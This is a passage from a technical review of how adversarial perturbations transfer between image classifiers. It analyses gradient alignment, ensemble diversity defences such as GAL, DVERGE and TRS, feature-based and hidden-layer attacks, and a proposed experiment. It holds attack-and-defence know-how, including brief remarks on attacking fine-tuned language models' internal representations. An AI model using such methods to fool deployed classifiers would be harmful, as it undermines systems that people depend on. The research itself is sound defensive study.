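Cox and Bunzel doubt that a model can be fully tested against transferred attacks. They reason that full testing would require finding every adversarial subspace the model shares with any possible source model, and that these subspaces are large and likely to intersect. They base their doubts on the count of 25 dimensions as well as the claim about intersection.

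Testers who own a model can use its gradient instead of searching blindly. For a two-class linear model, one step along the gradient shows whether any perturbation within the size limit can cause an error, whether the model has one fooling direction or 700. Dimension would matter if testers had to search blindly. In a 25-dimensional space, they would need at least 33 million tests per image to ensure that every direction lies within 30° of a tested one.

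Testers can also limit the risk without mapping the intersections, by analysing the target alone. If a proof shows that no perturbation within the budget changes the label of an image, no source model can supply one. Complete coverage may still be infeasible, regardless of how many directions the target shares with other models, because such proofs take a lot of computation for large networks and ordinary attacks can miss errors when the gradient is misleading.

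Cox and Bunzel propose testing with several source models, some similar to the target and some dissimilar. They measure similarity by centred kernel alignment (CKA), which compares two networks' activations on the same inputs. They suggest scores above about 0.55 for the similar models and below about 0.35 for the dissimilar ones. This plan doesn't depend on the figure of 25, but it assumes that CKA is a good guide to transfer. That assumption could fail because two networks can represent images similarly without having similar input gradients.

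Their paper also cites a 2018 analysis by Demontis and colleagues that relates transfer to the size of the target's input gradients, the alignment between source and target gradients, and the variability of the loss used to compute the attack. The first two correspond to quantities in the linear formulas. A larger gradient brings the boundary closer for a given difference in scores, and the alignment is c. Testers can measure both directly for any source model they have.

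## Experiments that change what two models share

In the linear model, the direction count and the transfer rate both rise with ε/m, so a correlation between them would reveal little about cause. A few researchers have instead changed what two models share and measured transfer again. They changed the models' gradients, the features the models use, or the coordinates in which the attacker expresses the perturbation.

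### Training an ensemble to have misaligned gradients

Kariyappa and Qureshi wanted the members of an ensemble to share fewer adversarial directions. Existing ways of measuring dimension were too slow or not differentiable, which ruled them out as part of a training loss. They used the cosine between the members' loss gradients as a stand-in. For members with gradients g₁ to g_N at an image, the gradient alignment loss is

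GAL = ln Σ exp(cos(gₐ, g_b)),

with the sum running over every pair of members. Diversity training minimises the members' average classification loss plus λ × GAL, with λ = 0.5.

The formula is meant to smoothly approximate the largest cosine between any two members, but it behaves more like an average. With five members, GAL is 3.30 if all the gradients point the same way, 2.46 if two point the same way and the rest are orthogonal, and 2.30 if all are orthogonal. The penalty therefore does little to stop one pair of members from staying aligned.

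Each ensemble had five networks. The attacker trained a separate ensemble with the same architectures and data, ran five gradient-based attacks on it, and tested the resulting adversarial examples on the target. The table gives the target's accuracy under whichever attack worked best. The small and large max-norm budgets are 0.1 and 0.3 on MNIST, and 0.03 and 0.09 on CIFAR-10.

| Ensemble | Training | Clean accuracy | Lowest accuracy, small budget | Lowest accuracy, large budget |
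|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three convolutional layers, MNIST | Ordinary | 99.4% | 85.7% | 0.7% |
| Same | Diversity | 99.2% | 96.9% | 16.9% |
| Four convolutional layers, CIFAR-10 | Ordinary | 85.1% | 8.8% | 2.8% |
| Same | Diversity | 82.4% | 35.0% | 5.6% |
| ResNet-20, CIFAR-10 | Ordinary | 88.9% | 8.6% | 3.2% |
| Same | Diversity | 84.0% | 50.0% | 11.7% |
| Mixed architectures, CIFAR-10 | Ordinary | 89.7% | 10.6% | 3.1% |
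| Same | Diversity | 88.2% | 42.4% | 7.1% |

Diversity training clearly helped at the small budget, but the change in gradients may not explain all of the improvement. Kariyappa and Qureshi also trained the diverse ensembles on noisy copies of the images, and they don't mention doing so for the ordinary ensembles. Training on noise can push the decision boundary away from the images, which would reduce transfer even if the gradients stayed aligned.

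Ensemble adversarial training, which adds perturbed images from another network to the training set, did better than training that pushes the gradients apart. It raised the four-layer CIFAR-10 ensemble's lowest accuracy under small perturbations to 59.9%, and combining the two methods raised it to 66.9%. Transfer can therefore be reduced without misaligning the gradients.

Kariyappa and Qureshi measured dimension after training, and the GAAS search found fewer directions on the diverse ensemble. But they treated the whole ensemble as one model and did not count the directions that two members share, or those that the attacker's ensemble shares with the target. A low cosine cannot replace such a count, because in the two-gradient formula for linear models, lowering the cosine from 1 to 0 halves the number of common directions.

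### Later tests of diversity training

Bui, Le and colleagues (2021), in *Improving Ensemble Robustness by Collaboratively Promoting and Demoting Adversarial Robustness*, object that gradient alignment is unreliable on high-dimensional data and hard to extend beyond two members. Their introduction doesn't test either point, but geometry gives both some support. Two gradients can point in opposite directions, but the pairwise cosines among five gradients cannot average less than −0.25. In a high-dimensional space, gradients may also be nearly orthogonal before any penalty is applied. A penalty on the cosine would have had little to reduce in the ImageNet networks with gradient cosines of 0.01 to 0.04, yet transfer between them was still high at a large budget.

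*DVERGE* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) retested the method on CIFAR-10 with ensembles of ResNet-20 networks. In a three-member ensemble, more than 80% of perturbations transferred between two of the members at a budget of 0.03. The averaging in GAL would permit this pattern, but the paper does not report the members' cosines.

DVERGE, a method for training ensembles, works on features instead of gradients. It slightly alters an image until a hidden layer of one member responds as it would to an unrelated image, then trains the other members to give the altered image its original label. Only 3% to 6% of perturbations transferred between members of a three-member DVERGE ensemble.

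Yang and colleagues also attacked ensembles with perturbations generated from separately trained ensembles. They counted an image as correct only if the target classified all 30 perturbed versions correctly. By this measure, ordinary ensembles had 0% accuracy at this perturbation budget.

| Target ensemble | Accuracy, ordinary source ensembles | Accuracy, source ensembles trained like the target |
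|---|---|---|
| Diversity training, 3 members | 39.8% | 13.8% |
| Diversity training, 5 members | 33.3% | 9.2% |
| Diversity training, 8 members | 21.7% | 5.4% |
| DVERGE, 3 members | 51.0% | 23.8% |
| DVERGE, 5 members | 55.0% | 26.7% |
| DVERGE, 8 members | 65.0% | 32.0% |

Adding members made diversity training less effective at this budget, which supports the objection about larger ensembles. (At a budget of 0.01, the number of members made little difference.)

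The last column is closer to a test of sharing, because only the source's training method changes. Accuracy fell by half or more when the source had the same kind of training as the target. The experiment doesn't separate two possible explanations for this. The defence may work partly by making the target unlike ordinary models, or a diverse source may produce stronger perturbations because they have to fool several dissimilar networks at once.

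DVERGE also changed the distance to the boundary. A three-member DVERGE ensemble had 37.4% accuracy under a direct attack at a budget of 0.01, compared with 1.1% for an ordinary ensemble. A target that is harder to fool directly is usually harder to fool by transfer too. However, *Adversarial Vulnerability of Randomized Ensembles* (2022) examined three-member ensembles from DVERGE and two other methods and found that none of the members was robust on its own, even though perturbations transferred poorly between them.

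*TRS* (2021) gives a theoretical reason why misaligned gradients may not be enough. It proves an upper limit on the transfer rate of attacks that aim for a chosen wrong label. The limit rises with

εB(1 + √((1 + S)/2)) + βε²,

where B is the largest gradient length in either model, S is the highest cosine between their gradients at any input, and β is the fastest rate at which either gradient changes with distance. Making aligned gradients orthogonal lowers the factor in brackets from 2 to 1.71. Halving B reduces the first term by half, so shorter gradients can do more than orthogonal ones. This is a guarantee for the worst case, and actual transfer may depend on the cosine more strongly.

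The defence in *TRS* penalises both the cosine between members' gradients and the gradients' length near each image. On CIFAR-10, its ensemble kept 50.5% accuracy under direct projected gradient descent at a budget of 0.01, compared with 0.0% with only the cosine penalty. *TRS* also reports that transfer between members remained high after diversity training, and attributes this to a lack of smoothness. But shorter gradients move the boundary away from an image if the difference between the label scores stays the same, so the full method changes the margin as well as the similarity.

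Researchers still use gradient alignment as one of several methods. *Two is Better than One* (2025) presents a compact ensemble defence that can use any of four diversity methods, including a version of GAL. For ResNet-18, accuracy differs by less than two percentage points across the four methods, so gradient alignment has no clear advantage there.

### Setting the angle between two gradients

In *Reducing Adversarial Example Transferability Using Gradient Regularization*, Adam, Smirnov and colleagues (2019) trained pairs of LeNet networks on MNIST to have gradients at a chosen angle, with 20 pairs for each setting. They also made the gradient lengths similar within each pair, so that differences in length would not obscure the effect of the angle. This makes their experiment a cleaner test of gradient direction than diversity training.

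The experiments used an iterative gradient-sign attack with a max-norm budget of 1.0 and a Carlini–Wagner attack with a confidence margin of 40. The table averages the transfer rates in the two directions.

| Training goal for the gradients | Average cosine reached | Transfer, iterative attack | Transfer, Carlini–Wagner |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.21 | 29% | 5% |
| Parallel | Not reported | 73% | 69% |
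| Perpendicular | 0.00 | 13% | 2% |
| Opposite | About −0.9 | 46% | 47% |

Making two models' gradients perpendicular cut transfer between them by about half, and making the gradients parallel raised it sharply. This is good evidence that gradient direction affects transfer, at least between small MNIST networks with the same architecture.

The result for opposite gradients does not fit the linear model, in which a step towards one network's boundary would lead away from the other's. Adam and colleagues suggest two reasons: the gradients were not exactly opposite, and a long step might pass a peak in the second network's confidence, after which the confidence falls again. A ten-class network can also have boundaries on both sides of an image, so moving away from one may lead to another.

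The max-norm budget of 1.0 makes such effects likely, because it is enough to turn any image into any other when pixel values run from 0 to 1. Adam and colleagues chose this unusually large value to get high success rates on the source model. The penalty acts on the gradient at the training images, but an iterative attack follows the gradient far from them. This may also be why perpendicular gradients did not eliminate transfer.

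Low transfer did not remove shared perturbations either. Adam and colleagues note that an attacker who knows two perpendicular gradients can average them and fool both models. They calculate that this takes twice the perturbation, but their averaged step is shorter than the original one. At equal ℓ2 lengths, the attacker needs only √2 times as much, which matches the threshold for two linear models.

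A separate experiment varied gradient length. One network in each pair had a gradient length of 0.1, and the other's ranged from 0.5 to 7. As the second network's gradient length increased, transfer from it to the first fell from 82% to 14%, while transfer from the first to the second fell only from 82% to 77%.

Adam and colleagues attribute this asymmetry at least partly to gradient length. But the first network's gradient length did not change, and in a linear model a source's gradient length does not affect the direction of its attack. The fall to 14% therefore suggests that training for a longer gradient also changed the gradient's direction or the curvature around it. That should have reduced transfer both ways, but the second network's boundary probably also moved closer to the images, which would have made that network easier to fool. Measuring the cosines and boundary distances would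 have tested this.

### Giving two models different features

The two-pixel experiment by Tramèr and colleagues changed the training data instead of adding a penalty. It cut transfer between a linear and a quadratic model from over 60% to zero, although both models remained easy to fool. Both had over 98% accuracy on the original digits.

The added pattern is an XOR of the signs of two central pixels, meaning that the label depends on whether the signs match. No weighted sum of the two pixel values separates matching signs from opposite ones, so a linear model cannot use the pattern and relies on the shape of the digit. A quadratic model can multiply the two values, and the sign of the product gives the label perfectly.

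Tramèr and colleagues fooled the quadratic model by flipping the sign of one of these two pixels. It must have been only one, because flipping both would leave their product unchanged. The linear model does not use either pixel, so the flip does not affect it. A standard gradient perturbation fools the linear model but does not change the product's sign.

Even if two models each have many adversarial directions, perturbations may not transfer between them. Suppose a simplified quadratic model uses only the product of two pixels, both with value a. Moving either pixel past zero causes an error, so m is a. At a budget just over 5a, this model has at least 25 orthogonal fooling directions, and so does a linear model with the same m. But a perturbation that changes only features used by one model and not the other will never fool the second.

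The experiment shows that two models can both be accurate and vulnerable without perturbations transferring between them. It doesn't measure how the number of shared directions affects transfer, because Tramèr and colleagues did not count directions on either model. The pattern is also artificial, and they leave open whether real datasets contain anything like it.

### Attacking pixels and attacking hidden layers

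*Understanding Adversarial Transfer* keeps the networks the same and changes where the attacker adds the perturbation. The researchers took 20 CIFAR-10 images of one class and optimised a single perturbation to move them all into another chosen class, using one, three, five or seven of their ten ResNet-18 networks as sources. They added the perturbation either to the pixels or to the activations at one of four depths.

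Pixel perturbations worked about as well on the other networks as on the sources, or slightly worse. Hidden-layer perturbations generally failed to transfer. The main exception was the first layer tested, where some did transfer, perhaps because the networks' representations had not yet diverged much. Larger perturbations were more effective on the sources but did not transfer better, and using more source networks made no apparent difference.

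The explanation depends on the networks sharing input coordinates. Suppose one network computes f(x) = w · φ(x), where φ(x) is its hidden representation and w is a list of output weights. If a second network uses the same representation and weights, both rotated by Q, it gives the same output for every image. Any change to the pixels therefore affects both outputs equally. But if an attacker adds the same δ to each network's hidden representation, the first output changes by w · δ and the second by (Qw) · δ.

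For a random rotation, the effect on the second network is usually tiny and is as likely to hinder the attacker as to help. With 512 hidden units, the chance that it is even a fifth as large as the effect on the first network, in either direction, is below one in 10,000. The error regions in the two networks' hidden spaces are equally large but oriented differently, so there is almost no transfer in this example.

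Attacks on internal inputs did transfer when the models' representations aligned. The researchers fine-tuned one language model in several ways, producing 13 versions whose internal representations had cosine similarities above 0.9. Attacks on one version often worked on the others. Similar attacks mostly failed between independently developed models, whose cosine similarities were below 0.05. However, the fine-tuned versions also had nearly the same weights, so they had much more in common than aligned representations.

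The comparison for image classifiers keeps the networks and their training fixed, but the perturbation sizes are harder to compare. The researchers tried max-norm budgets from 0.25 to 1.0 on both pixels and activations, although a change of 0.5 can be large in one layer and small in another. On a pixel scale from 0 to 1, even 0.25 is about eight times the usual CIFAR-10 budget of 8/255.

### Varying the number of shared directions alone

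None of these experiments varies the number of shared directions while holding the minimum fooling distance and the budget fixed. Diversity training and DVERGE may change the distance, and Adam and colleagues matched gradient lengths within pairs but did not report boundary distances. The two-pixel pattern replaces the features the models share, and the hidden-layer attacks change the space the attacker works in. Together, the experiments show that alignment affects transfer, but not whether the number of shared directions has an effect of its own.

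This question cannot be tested with two linear models, because the cosine c and the ratio ε/m determine how many directions they have in common. That number cannot change while c and ε/m stay fixed. The experiment needs models with several separate boundaries around each image, like the walls around the point in the cubical room.

Researchers could control how many patterns two networks share by adding the patterns to the training images themselves. Every image would get the same set of faint, mutually orthogonal patterns, all at equal strength, but images of the second class would have one pattern reversed. A network would have to use every pattern to classify accurately, so an attacker could cause an error by reversing any one of them. To give each network its own set, researchers would train it on images in which only those patterns predict the label and the rest have random signs.

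Suppose every pattern puts a flat boundary at distance m, and the ℓ2 budget is 1.2m. Each pattern provides exactly one orthogonal fooling direction, because the budget is too small for two orthogonal directions to cross the same boundary. The attacker picks one of the source's directions at random and tries it on the target. If a direction works only when the target uses the same pattern, the results should be as follows.

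| Directions in each network | Shared directions | Cosine between gradients | Expected transfer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 | 0.5 | 50% |
| 20 | 10 | 0.5 | 50% |
| 20 | 5 | 0.25 | 25% |

The main test compares the first two rows, where the number of shared directions doubles while the distance, budget, cosine and shared fraction stay the same. If transfer between trained networks were clearly higher in the second row, the number of shared directions would itself affect transfer. The third row doubles each network's dimension without adding shared directions. This should reduce transfer, contrary to the idea that more adversarial dimensions always make transfer more likely.

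Real networks would not learn perfectly flat or equally distant boundaries, so the researchers would have to measure m on both networks, count the directions with a constrained search, and compare only images for which these values match the design. They would also need random perturbations of the same length as a control. A single gradient step would be a poor attack because it divides the perturbation among all the patterns. With ten patterns, a step of 1.2m moves the image only 0.38m towards each boundary and causes no error even on the source network.
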